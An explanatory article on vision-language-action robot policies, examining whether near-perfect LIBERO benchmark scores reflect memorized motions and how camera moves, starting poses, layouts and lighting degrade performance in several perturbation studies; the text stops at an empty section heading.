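# Memorized motions and brittleness in pretrained robot policies when the scene changes

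## What are these robot policies, and how can a high score mislead?

A robot policy is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement, many times a second. In recent years, researchers have built many policies on vision-language models, which are neural networks that learned to relate pictures and text from very large internet collections. Such a policy is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It receives camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") and returns commands for the arm. On the standard simulated test, the best VLAs succeed in well over 90% of trials, but their scores fall when someone moves an object or the camera, or changes the arm's starting pose. What that drop means depends on how the policies learn and what the standard test contains.

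### Learning by imitation

Most of these policies learn by copying people. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records, at every instant, the camera images and the command. One recorded success is a demonstration. Training then turns control into prediction: the network receives the images from time t, together with the instruction, and an algorithm adjusts its weights until the output comes close to the command the person gave at time t. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write the quantity to minimise, under the usual name of behavioural cloning, as an average over all demonstrations and time steps of

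L( π(o≤t ; T), a_t )

Here π is the policy, o≤t is everything observed up to time t, T is the task, a_t is the recorded action, and L is a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

The penalty only compares the predicted movements with the recorded ones. It doesn't measure whether the bowl ended up on the plate, or whether the prediction depended on the part of the image where the bowl was. A network that predicts the recorded commands by locating the bowl therefore receives the same penalty as one that predicts them equally well from a memorized path.

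### From images to movements

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the best-known open model. A vision encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the format a language model uses to represent words, and the language model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) processes the image patches and the instruction together. At each time step, it outputs seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. Because a language model emits tokens from a fixed vocabulary, *OpenVLA* divides the range of each number into 256 bins and replaces the 256 least used tokens with these bins, so the model outputs each small movement of the arm as seven tokens.

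Producing that sentence word by word takes a third of a second on a data-centre GPU, which is too slow for smooth control. Most newer VLAs therefore predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the arm carries out before the policy receives another image. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) uses chunks of eight steps in simulation and runs all eight before predicting again, which improved both speed and success in its tests. The simulator takes 20 commands a second, so the arm moves for 0.4 seconds without using a new image.

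Training usually has three stages, which use very different amounts of data. OpenVLA began as a vision-language model whose components had probably been trained on trillions of tokens of text and images. Its developers then trained it on 970,000 recorded episodes from many kinds of real robot, going through the collection 27 times. The last stage is fine-tuning, in which the policy is trained further on demonstrations of the same tasks that researchers then test it on. For one suite of the standard benchmark, that means at most 500 demonstrations, about one for every two thousand episodes in the previous stage.

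Five models recur in the experiments. OpenVLA, the 7-billion-parameter model just described, uses a single fixed camera and predicts one step at a time. OpenVLA-OFT, the product of Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning recipe, starts from the same pretrained model but outputs whole chunks of continuous values in one pass. Its usual version also receives images from a wrist camera. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, pairs a vision-language model with a separate part that generates each chunk by flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and shifts them in several steps until they form a movement. π0-FAST predicts tokens, as OpenVLA does, but compresses each chunk first so that it needs fewer of them. π0.5 is the successor to π0 and, according to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has a larger architecture and more diverse training data.

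### The LIBERO benchmark

The test on which nearly all of these models report a score is LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm. Liu and colleagues designed it for a different question. They wanted to know whether a robot that learns tasks one after another keeps the old ones, and whether the old ones help with the new. For this they generated 130 tasks and had people record 50 demonstrations of each. VLA papers generally use forty of the tasks, in four suites of ten:

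- In LIBERO-Spatial every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls, and only their location tells them apart.
- In LIBERO-Object the arm picks up a different object in each task, for instance a bottle of salad dressing that belongs in a basket.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same arrangement for all ten tasks and changes only what the robot should do with them.
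- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, consists of longer tasks with several steps, in varied scenes.

Scoring is automatic and all-or-nothing. Each task has a logical condition on the state of the simulated world. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the condition is that the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. A trial succeeds if the condition becomes true before time runs out, no matter how the arm moved.

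Time limits vary between papers, which is one reason their scores differ slightly. Liu and colleagues allowed 600 steps for every task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) allows 220 on Spatial, 280 on Object, 300 on Goal and 520 on Long, while *ELMO* (2026) allows 280 on Spatial. According to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the default limits in the LeRobot software library are just above the length of the longest training demonstration in each suite, with as few as fifteen steps, or three quarters of a second, to spare on Long. A policy that misses a grasp, backs off and tries again may well run out of time, so the scoring favours motions about as direct as the demonstrator's.

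The present way of using LIBERO goes back at least to *OpenVLA*, which dropped the sequence of tasks. The paper fine-tuned its model on the demonstrations of one suite and then tested it on that suite's ten tasks, with 500 trials for each of three random seeds. Later papers took the same approach, usually with 50 trials per task from a fixed list of starting states that comes with the benchmark. The table gives average success over the four suites, in percent. The first column of figures comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and the second from the unperturbed trials in *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

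| Model | Fei and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 91.9 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | – |
| π0.5 | – | 96.9 |

Some of these scores are slightly inflated. Kim and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT at intervals during fine-tuning and reported the best result of each run, so they used the test itself to help choose the model. But Cui and colleagues got a score within half a point of theirs, so the effect cannot be large. The more serious doubt is about what a 97% score is evidence of, even when it is measured correctly.

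### What changes between training and test

Zhou and colleagues, whose preprint extends LIBERO with harder variants, put the doubt in formal terms. They describe a task as a triple

T = (l, e, G)

in which l is the instruction, e an environment instance, and G a test that returns 1 if a given state of the world satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The environment instance has three parts of its own, e = (W, O, R₀): the visual surroundings W, the set of objects O, and their initial arrangement R₀. A policy's score on the task is the probability that G returns 1 at some moment within the time limit.

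A prime marks each element of the test task that corresponds to a given training task. In standard LIBERO, l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O and G′ = G, so the robot gets the same instruction in the same room, with the same objects and the same success condition. Only R₀′ differs from R₀, and Zhou and colleagues call the difference "so subtle as to be visually imperceptible".

Liu and colleagues print one scene file in full, for the task with the drawer and the bowl. The bowl can start anywhere in a square that extends 0.025 units to each side of a central point. The plate has a square of the same size, the cabinet can shift by 0.01, and the rotation of all three is fixed. The file doesn't state a unit, but it is probably the metre, which would make the bowl's square five centimetres wide. Somebody comparing two extreme cases side by side would probably notice the difference, so "imperceptible" is a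 bit strong, and other scenes may allow more or less variation. In this scene, though, the bowl starts within the same small patch of the table in both the demonstrations and the test.

### A grasp that needs no camera

An example shows why the size of that patch matters. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a block 5 cm wide with a gripper that opens to 8 cm. When the gripper is centred over the block, there is 1.5 cm of clearance on each side. Someone records one successful grasp with the block on a marked spot. In the test, the block starts at a random position up to 1 cm to the left or right of the mark.

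Policy A does not use the camera image. It replays the recording, in which the hand moves to the mark, lowers, closes and lifts. The block is never more than 1 cm off the mark and the clearance is 1.5 cm, so the block is always between the fingers when they start to close, and they push it to the middle. Policy A succeeds in all 50 trials. Policy B finds the block in the image and moves the hand there, and it also succeeds in all 50. However many more trials were run within 1 cm of the mark, they would not distinguish the two policies. If the block is placed 10 cm away, only Policy B picks it up.

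In general, playback works as long as the block is displaced by no more than half the difference between the gripper's opening and the block's width. If the block can instead start anywhere up to 2.5 cm to either side of the mark, with every position equally likely, Policy A's success rate drops to 60%, because it still catches the block at displacements up to 1.5 cm and misses the rest. A score near 100% on this test would show that a policy uses its cameras at least a little. A policy that goes to the mark and corrects by one centimetre in the right direction would pass every trial, but it might be unable to find the block on the other side of the table.

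The real policies could therefore fall anywhere between trajectory replay and visual grounding. Trajectory replay means producing a motion close to a demonstrated one, whether or not it suits the current scene. Visual grounding means using the current image to locate the object that the instruction names.

Two facts about LIBERO are reasons to take the replay end of this range seriously. First, before fine-tuning, the OpenVLA team replayed the recorded commands from all 2,000 demonstrations of the four suites in the simulator and discarded the 307 that no longer completed the task. The other 1,693 worked with no visual feedback, and OpenVLA trained on those. The 15% that failed presumably started from the same layouts in which people had recorded them, which suggests that some simulated grasps are sensitive to small differences and that blind playback is not safe everywhere. Whether the recordings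 that worked would also succeed from the slightly different layouts of the test depends, as in the example, on clearances.

The second is a policy designed to work from stored motions. In *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, Wang (2026) built a memory that holds, for each frame of each demonstration, a compact code for what the robot observed and the chunk of commands that followed. During a trial, the program compares the current observation with the stored codes, blends the chunks according to how well their codes match, and passes the blend to a small network that corrects it. The system has 14 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion, and no robot pretraining. With one memory for all forty tasks, it scores 92.2% on LIBERO. Both the lookup and the correction use the camera images, so the policy does more than replay motions blindly. But Wang also reports, from experiments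 that include other benchmarks, that none of the correctors tested could extend the motions beyond the workspace covered by the demonstrations, so a policy can evidently have that limit and still score above 90% on LIBERO.

None of this proves that OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5 replays memorized motions. The standard score can't show whether they do, because within such a small area of the table, a policy that replays motions and one that perceives the scene can get the same score. Zhou and colleagues do attribute the high scores to "rote memorization", but they base this on trials in which they altered the scene.

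## Which changes to a scene break a policy, and by how much?

The broadest study of altered scenes is LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2025 and presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. They took the forty usual LIBERO tasks and changed one factor of the scene at a time, always leaving the task possible. A controlled change of this kind is a perturbation. The study covers seven factors:

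- Camera: the scene camera, which views the whole table, moves back to as much as twice its distance, moves round the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Starting pose: the joints of the arm begin at different angles.
- Layout: extra objects from a stock of 416 stand on the table, or the target object (the one the instruction asks the robot to handle) starts in a new position and orientation.
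- Lighting: the light changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.
- Background: walls and table get new surfaces from a stock of 950 textures.
- Image noise: the images suffer from blur, fog, or distortion like that of textured glass.
- Instruction: a language model rewrites the sentence, so that "push the plate to the front of the stove" may become "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove".

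The paper reports 21 components within these factors, but its appendix describes only 20. Fei and colleagues tested ten models fine-tuned only on the ordinary LIBERO scenes. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for five of them, and its last column gives the average loss, in percentage points, over all ten.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | π0 | π0-FAST | Average loss, ten models |
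|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 | – |
| Camera | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 62 |
| Starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 60 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 40 |
| Layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 30 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 30 |
| Instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 25 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 23 |

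On average, moving the scene camera and changing the starting pose did by far the most damage, but the effects varied widely across the ten models. New camera positions lowered π0-FAST's score by 19 points and UniVLA's by 91. One design also has a large influence on the averages, since three of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT and a fourth, RIPT-VLA, is OpenVLA-OFT after further training by trial and error. Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, but further tests in the same paper suggest this is because the models make little use of the instruction.

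The same paper reports results on two sets of tasks, so its other figures can differ from these by several points. The table above uses the first set, which has 14,000 candidate tasks, with 500 variants for each combination of the four suites and seven factors. Fei and colleagues then removed the tasks that all or most models solved and balanced the components, leaving the 10,030 tasks in the published benchmark. On those, OpenVLA-OFT scores slightly lower than before with a moved camera (56.4%) and a new starting pose (31.9%), but slightly higher with new lighting (88.7%) and new backgrounds (93.3%). Removing easy tasks can't raise a score, so the balancing must have also changed the mix of tasks.

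How the factors rank in severity also depends on the task. In LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one arrangement of objects, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds slightly less often with a changed layout (59.1%) than with a moved camera (62.0%). For π0-FAST, the gap is 19 points in the same direction. In LIBERO-Spatial, a changed layout hardly affects OpenVLA-OFT, which still succeeds in 93.9% of trials.

The newer model π0.5 loses much less. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that it scores 84.6% over the whole benchmark, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues report 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, but weighting their seven factors equally gives 71.4%, so the two papers probably agree.

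### Lighting, surfaces and blurred images

New textures on the walls and table hardly affected two of the three OpenVLA-OFT models. The standard version lost 4.7 points, and the version without a camera on the robot's wrist lost 2.8. The third version, which was trained on all four suites together, lost 14. Some other models lost much more. OpenVLA lost 51 points, and WorldVLA, which learns to predict future images as well as actions, lost 65.

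A small loss here is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that a policy locates the object it handles. Policy A in the earlier example, which replays a recording without a camera, would lose nothing. Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, and success fell to nearly zero, so the models they tested do depend on the images. But this test doesn't show how the models use them. A black frame resembles nothing in the training data, and it would also disable a policy that used the image only to select one of its memorized motions.

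In a second version of this test, Fei and colleagues blacked out only the scene camera. Three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3% of trials. They infer that several models lost only about ten points under new lighting because the wrist camera views the object from close up. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have only the scene camera, lost 72, 57 and 50 points under new lighting.

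Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist camera is a better test of this idea, because the two versions are mostly the same otherwise. Under new lighting, the version with the wrist camera lost 11 points and the version without it lost 27, so the camera does help. But OpenVLA, which uses the same pretrained model and one camera, lost 45 points more than the one-camera version of OpenVLA-OFT, so something else in the newer fine-tuning recipe must matter too. The paper doesn't explain why π0-FAST, on the filtered benchmark, succeeds in 95.3% of Goal trials under new lighting but only 37.0% of Spatial trials, although it does better on Spatial than on Goal under each of the other six changes.

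Blur, fog and distortion separated the models more clearly. π0-FAST lost 10 points and π0 lost 15, while Nora, WorldVLA and UniVLA lost about 70 each. The wrist camera again seems to help, since OpenVLA-OFT lost 20 points with it and 44 without. The noise comes in five strengths, and the strongest Gaussian blur is ten times as wide as the weakest. Blur that strong may remove details that any observer would need, so some of these failures may not be faults in the policy.

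A policy that tolerates visual changes can still fail when the arm starts in a different pose. The one-camera version of OpenVLA-OFT is barely affected by new backgrounds but fails in more than half of its trials when the starting pose changes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) found the same pattern with a training method that targets visual shifts. The method made its model much less brittle to those shifts, but new starting poses and reworded instructions still caused failures, and the total score was only 50.8%.

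### Extra objects and moved objects

The layout factor combines two different tests, which Fei and colleagues also scored separately. π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA succeeded almost as often as before with extra objects on the table, but their success rates fell steeply when the target object was in a new position. π0's 24-point loss in the results table therefore combines a small loss and a large one.

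The preprint shows the split between extra objects and moved targets only in a chart, and UniVLA fits poorly with the description that extra objects have almost no effect. Its combined layout score fell from 95.2% to 34.3%. Even if UniVLA failed every trial with a moved target, those trials would have to make up nearly two thirds of the layout trials for extra objects to have had almost no effect.

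Fei and colleagues take the result with extra objects as a sign that the models focus on the target, and the result with moved targets as a sign that they have memorized its position. Memorized positions would be enough to explain both results. A policy that reaches for the position the object occupied in the demonstrations doesn't need to tell the target from its neighbours. Adding objects would affect it no more than it would affect a policy that finds the target in the image, so only moving the target distinguishes the two policies.

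Extra objects can cause failures. The preprint shows trials in which a policy mistook a nearby object for the plate, and one in which the arm hit an object in its way. Extra objects did more harm in an earlier study, *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which placed the target and other objects at random in another simulator and tested seven publicly available models, including OpenVLA. On average, the models picked up the target in 17.3% of scenes when it was alone on the table and in 8.3% when four other objects were present. When the task was to move one object next to another, success fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. In one example, a policy that had correctly picked up a Pepsi can took a 7 Up can instead when two other cans were on the table.

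This fits the idea that nearby objects matter more when a policy can't rely on a memorized location. The comparison is loose, however, because the models and tasks differ from those in LIBERO-Plus, and most trials failed even without extra objects. Wang and colleagues also found no significant difference between extra objects that resembled the target and ones that did not, which is surprising if the models were confusing one object with another.

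### Does the ranking depend on the strength of each change?

The loss from any factor depends on how strongly the researchers apply it. The preprint's abstract describes "modest perturbations", but moving the camera 75 degrees round the table, or to twice its distance, produces a very different picture. The joint angles change by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be about 6 to 29 degrees. Even this range is uncertain, because Fei and colleagues label the sample pictures in their conference appendix with the norm of the joint change (the square root of the summed squares) and give values above 3, whereas turning seven joints by 0.5 each would produce a norm of only 1.3. The appendix gives no distance for moved targets.

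There is no common scale for comparing a change in camera angle with a change in joint angle or a brick-wall background, so the finding that the camera matters more than the background applies to these particular settings. An older study, *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), used other settings and found a different order. It varied 14 factors across 20 simulated tasks and tested five robot-control methods that predate the current VLAs. Changing a single factor typically reduced success by 30 to 50%. Extra objects, the colour of the target object, and lighting were the most harmful.

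The camera ranked lower in that study for at least two reasons. First, Pumacay and colleagues shifted each camera by at most 0.1 units along any axis and turned it by at most 0.05, which is about 3 degrees if the unit is radians. Second, two of their policies used depth images to build a three-dimensional model of the scene before acting, so a new viewpoint hardly affected them. The policies that worked directly from flat colour images did perform worse when the camera moved. The study has no result for moved targets, because object positions varied in its ordinary training and test scenes and weren't counted as a perturbation.

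VLATest is closer to LIBERO-Plus on this point. Wang and colleagues reran 1,434 scenes in which one of the models they tested had succeeded. They multiplied or divided the brightness by up to 20 and, in separate trials, moved and turned the camera slightly while keeping the whole scene in view. The models still succeeded in 61.3% of the scenes with new lighting but only 34.0% of those with a new camera pose. For OpenVLA, the figures were 77.9% and 31.3%.

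Even small camera movements do harm in a different simulator, so the extreme angles in LIBERO-Plus can't fully explain the effect. It is less certain how much more harm a moved camera does than new lighting, because about three quarters of the difference in VLATest comes from one task, moving one object next to another. On that task, policies kept 95% of their successes under new lighting and 27% under a new camera pose. For picking up an object, the figures were 45% and 41%.

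Fei and colleagues partly address the problem of scale by grading tasks by difficulty. They ran four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) on every task in the benchmark and sorted the tasks by how many models succeeded, from Level 1 (all four) to Level 5 (none). Within one factor, the levels separate mild cases from severe ones and show where other models begin to fail.

The levels can't show which factor is more harmful, because a Level 3 camera task is by definition as hard for these four models as a Level 3 lighting task. The factors differ only in how many of their tasks fall into each level, which follows from the success rates. Judging by the scores on the filtered benchmark, an average of 1.4 of the four models solved each camera task, compared with 3.3 for each background task. Both numbers would change if the camera moved less. In *LIBERO-X*, a 2026 benchmark, Wang, Zhang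 and colleagues also object that levels built from model results can be biased and hard to interpret. A level doesn't correspond to any particular angle or distance, so it is little help in judging how far a camera can slip before the robot fails.

### Several changes at once

In a real room, the light, the camera and the objects may all differ from the training scene together. To measure what happens then, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with six of the factors (all but the instruction), singly and in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. For any pair, let s00 be the success rate with neither change, s10 and s01 the rates with one change each, and s11 the rate with both. If S is the sum of the four rates, the paper's "compositionality gap" is

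Δ = s11/S − [(s10 + s11)/S] × [(s01 + s11)/S]

Suppose someone pools equal numbers of trials from the four conditions and keeps only the successes. Then s11/S is the share of those successes in which both changes were present, and the two brackets are the shares in which each change was present. The gap is the covariance of the two changes among the successes. The formula becomes simpler after multiplying both sides by S²:

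S²Δ = s11(s00 + s10 + s01 + s11) − (s10 + s11)(s01 + s11)

The terms s11s10, s11s01 and s11² appear in both products and cancel, which leaves

S²Δ = s11 × s00 − s10 × s01

Since S² is positive, the gap is negative exactly when s11 × s00 is less than s10 × s01. Dividing both sides by s00² shows that this happens when the fraction of the original successes that remains under both changes is less than the product of the fractions that remain under each change alone.

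In this experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of trials with a new background, 57.30% with a moved camera, and 37.70% with both. The appendix doesn't give the rate with neither change, but the model's usual 97.1% reproduces the paper's significance statistic for this pair. With that rate, s11 × s00 = 0.377 × 0.971 = 0.366, and s10 × s01 = 0.8575 × 0.573 = 0.491. Dividing the difference by S² gives a gap of about −0.016, which looks tiny only because of that division. The new background alone leaves 88% of the original successes and the moved camera alone leaves 59%, so if the two effects were independent, both changes together would leave 52%, for a success rate of about 51%. The observed rate is 13 points lower.

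With a starting success rate of 97.1%, observed success is lower than expected for all fifteen pairs of changes, and twelve of these gaps are statistically significant in the paper's tests. The pair with the largest p-value is layout and lighting, where the success rate is 57.2% and the expected rate is 61%. The lowest success rate is 19.05%, for a moved camera combined with a new starting pose.

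Whether a combination of changes is worse than expected depends on the baseline. If the losses from the camera and the starting pose added up, nothing would be left of the original 97.1%, so 19% would be better than expected. Multiplying the surviving fractions is still the more natural baseline for success rates, and it may even be too low, because easy tasks would tend to survive both changes, which should push the joint rate above the product. A shortfall in every pair is therefore hard to dismiss, and tests of one change at a time probably overstate this model's robustness. Pumacay and colleagues applied all the compatible factors in one scene, which reduced success by at least 75%.

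For LIBERO-X, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on a new, more varied set of 2,520 demonstrations covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes. They then tested the models on five levels, each of which adds changes to those of the level before. The averages here are over the five models.

| Level | What it adds | Average success (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object position | 39.4 | 65.2 |
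| 2 | Larger shifts | 29.6 | 53.2 |
| 3 | Rearranged scenes, including swaps of target and other objects | 17.0 | 36.0 |
| 4 | New colours, textures and sizes, look-alikes, unfamiliar objects | 11.5 | 24.1 |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2 | 18.0 |

Rearranging the scene lowered success the most, by 12.7 points, or 43% of the successes left at Level 2. Level 3 also adds irrelevant objects, so its effect isn't due to swaps alone. The later drops were smaller in points, but the models had few successes left by then, and Level 4 removed about a third of them. Within Level 4, adding look-alike objects again did less harm than changing the target. π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of trials with look-alikes present and in 7.2% when the target was a kind of object missing from the training data.

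LIBERO-X doesn't test changes to the camera or the starting pose, so it can't confirm that they belong at the top of the LIBERO-Plus ranking. It does show that policies trained on varied demonstrations can still fail when objects move. The starting score may be low partly because the time limit is only 1.1 times the average human time. Longer limits raised success, but the gain levelled off beyond 1.3 times, and Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the models' abilities.

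*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (ICML 2026) groups its tests by how they relate to the training data rather than by physical factor. Its benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, has one tier for conditions like those in training, one for compositional generalization (usually, new combinations of familiar elements), and one for new domains. π0.5 did best in the compositional tier, scoring 64.0% on the spatial tests and 21.2% on the task tests.

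## Why do a moved camera and a new starting pose do so much damage?

Moving the scene camera doesn't change the objects, the arm or the correct movement, yet it lowered the scores of the ten models in LIBERO-Plus by an average of 62 points. Part of the reason is that a robot takes its commands in a coordinate system fixed to its base, where "20 cm forward" means away from the base, while an image shows where things are relative to the camera. To convert between the two, a policy needs to know the camera's position and angle relative to the base, and nobody gives it that information.

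Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, argue that a network trained from one viewpoint absorbs this conversion into its weights, where it stays the same after the camera has moved. If a point has position p_c in the camera's coordinates, its position in the robot's coordinates is

p_b = R p_c + τ

where R is a rotation and τ the camera's position. A movement is the difference between two points, so τ cancels:

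Δp_b = R Δp_c

A policy that commands small relative movements therefore depends on R but not on τ.

### A correct pixel and a wrong reach

An example with invented numbers shows what a wrong R does. A camera looks straight down at the table, one pixel covers one millimetre, and the top of the image points away from the robot. The hand is at the centre of the image, and a block 20 cm straight ahead of it appears 200 pixels above the centre. In training, the policy has learned to move the hand one millimetre forward for each pixel that the block appears above it.

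Now someone turns the camera 15 degrees about its line of sight. The block appears 193 pixels above the centre of the image and 52 pixels to one side (200 cos 15° and 200 sin 15°). The policy locates the block correctly in the image but still uses the old conversion, so the hand moves 19.3 cm forward and 5.2 cm sideways. It comes down 5.2 cm from the block, and the gripper in the earlier example could tolerate an error of only 1.5 cm.

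Whether the policy recovers depends on how it locates its own hand. If it finds both hand and block in the image, the next image shows a gap of 5.2 cm. The same 15-degree error then applies to a much shorter movement, which ends 1.4 cm from the block, close enough to grasp it. But if the policy takes the block's position from the image and the hand's from sensors in the arm, it computes the same wrong spot on the table from every new image.

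### What the wrist camera contributes

When the scene camera moves, a camera on the robot's wrist still produces the kind of image the policy was trained on. This fits the LIBERO-Plus results, in which OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. But π0 also takes several images and scored only 15.8%, so a second camera doesn't guarantee good performance.

In Fei and colleagues' black-frame tests, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of trials with only the wrist view. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) blacked out each camera in turn for π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Without the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 51.6%. Without the wrist camera, the rates were 13.1% and 12.2%.

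Suh and colleagues also erased just the objects from one camera's image while leaving them in place in the simulation. They tested versions of both models that take no readings from the arm's sensors. Success fell from about 95% to between 36.0% and 57.3% when the objects were erased from the scene view, and to 2.7% or less when they were erased from the wrist view. In the second case, the scene camera still showed every object, but neither model could use it to make up for the missing close view.

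Suh and colleagues separated the effect of losing information from the effect of a black frame's strangeness by replacing the network's internal code for the black frame with the average code over normal training images. With the scene camera blacked out, this raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 22.7% to 64.7%, even though the average contains no information about the current scene. More than half of the original loss therefore came from the strangeness of the input. Freezing the scene camera on its first frame did more harm than blacking it out, with the two models succeeding in only 5.8 to 9.3% of trials. A moved camera may do damage in a similar way, by supplying an image that the policy uses as if it were valid.

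### Making the conversion explicit

Li and colleagues' own model, CamVLA, predicts the conversion separately. One part of the network outputs the hand's next movement in the camera's coordinates, and another estimates R and τ from the same image. The program then multiplies the movement by R to get the command. The true camera position is used as a label during training, but the model must estimate it at test time. Li and colleagues left out the wrist camera so that the policy could not rely on a view that never changed.

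On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, the success rate of a π0 policy trained from a single viewpoint fell from 65.3% to 6.3% when the camera moved 15 degrees around the robot. The main comparison used policies trained on viewpoints 15 degrees apart and tested on the ones in between. Adding CamVLA raised average success over six tasks from 33.2% to 51.4% for π0 and from 28.4% to 38.4% for GR00T N1.7.

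Most of this gain isn't specific to new viewpoints. At the viewpoints used in training (taking the better of the two neighbours of each test range), CamVLA already scored 54.4% and π0 36.5%, which is the same gap of 18 points. Tests on a real Franka arm, with cameras turned away from their training positions, show much the same thing:

| Camera moved by | π0 (%) | π0 with CamVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
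| 0° | 63.3 | 79.0 |
| 5° | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| 10° | 39.3 | 55.3 |
| 15° | 16.0 | 29.3 |

CamVLA starts higher and loses about as many points. An explicit conversion seems to help a policy learn from several viewpoints at once more than it protects the policy from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They gave the model the true camera position in place of its own estimate. Success at new viewpoints was 52.3% when the training viewpoints were 15 degrees apart and 26.3% when they were 45 degrees apart. The conversion was exact in both cases, so it can't have caused the loss, which they attribute to the unfamiliar look of the scene. The paper also shows CamVLA working while a person holds and moves the camera, but it gives no success rates.

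### Training for the same movement from every view

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) leave the conversion inside the network and train the network to produce the same movement from different views. They reset the simulator to stored moments from the LIBERO demonstrations and rendered each moment from both the usual camera and a moved one. This gave 338,575 pairs of images, with one correct command per pair. They masked the wrist camera in training and testing because LIBERO-Plus never moves it, so the policy could have relied on its unperturbed images.

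Their model, π0.5, uses flow matching, as π0 does. Let v₀ and v₁ be the shifts it predicts at one step from the usual and the moved camera, and u the correct shift. The penalty for a pair is

½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + λ‖v₁ − v₀‖²

The last term may look redundant, since the first part already pulls both predictions towards u. Writing m for the average of v₀ and v₁, and d for half their difference, turns the penalty into

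‖m − u‖² + (1 + 4λ)‖d‖²

So the extra term penalizes disagreement between the views more heavily without setting a new target. In Huang and colleagues' implementation, which averages the two parts over different numbers of dimensions, disagreement counts about 2.8 times as much as before. The table gives success in percent on ordinary LIBERO and on the camera trials of LIBERO-Plus.

| Training of π0.5 | Ordinary LIBERO | Moved camera, all | New distance | New position round the scene | Turned on the spot |
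|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 | 1.1 | 13.2 | 45.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus camera data | 78.7 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| Image pairs, no extra term | 93.6 | 79.8 | 72.7 | 79.9 | 87.2 |
| Image pairs, extra term | 94.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| Extra term on mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 | – | – | – |

Training images from other viewpoints account for 63 of the 70 points gained, and the extra term adds the other 7. The policy collapsed when Huang and colleagues applied the term to images of different moments, which call for different movements, so the term's benefit depends on pairing images of the same moment.

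Moving the camera straight back (the first row) was the most harmful camera change, with 1.1% success. It leaves R unchanged, so a wrong rotation can't explain the failures. Scale might explain them, because at twice the distance the 200-pixel gap in the example shrinks to 100 pixels and a fixed conversion moves the hand only halfway. Every object also looks smaller and less familiar, which probably matters too.

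In these tests the training cameras covered the same range as the test cameras. When Huang and colleagues withheld part of that range from training, the extra term still helped at new distances, new angles around the scene and new rotations on the spot, but it hurt performance when the camera rose to 15 degrees after training pairs that went only to 8. On a real robot with cameras in new places, the term raised success over three tasks from 48 to 67 of 90 trials. At the training positions, the two policies did about equally well (80 and 79 of 90).

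### Movements tied to the arm's own pose

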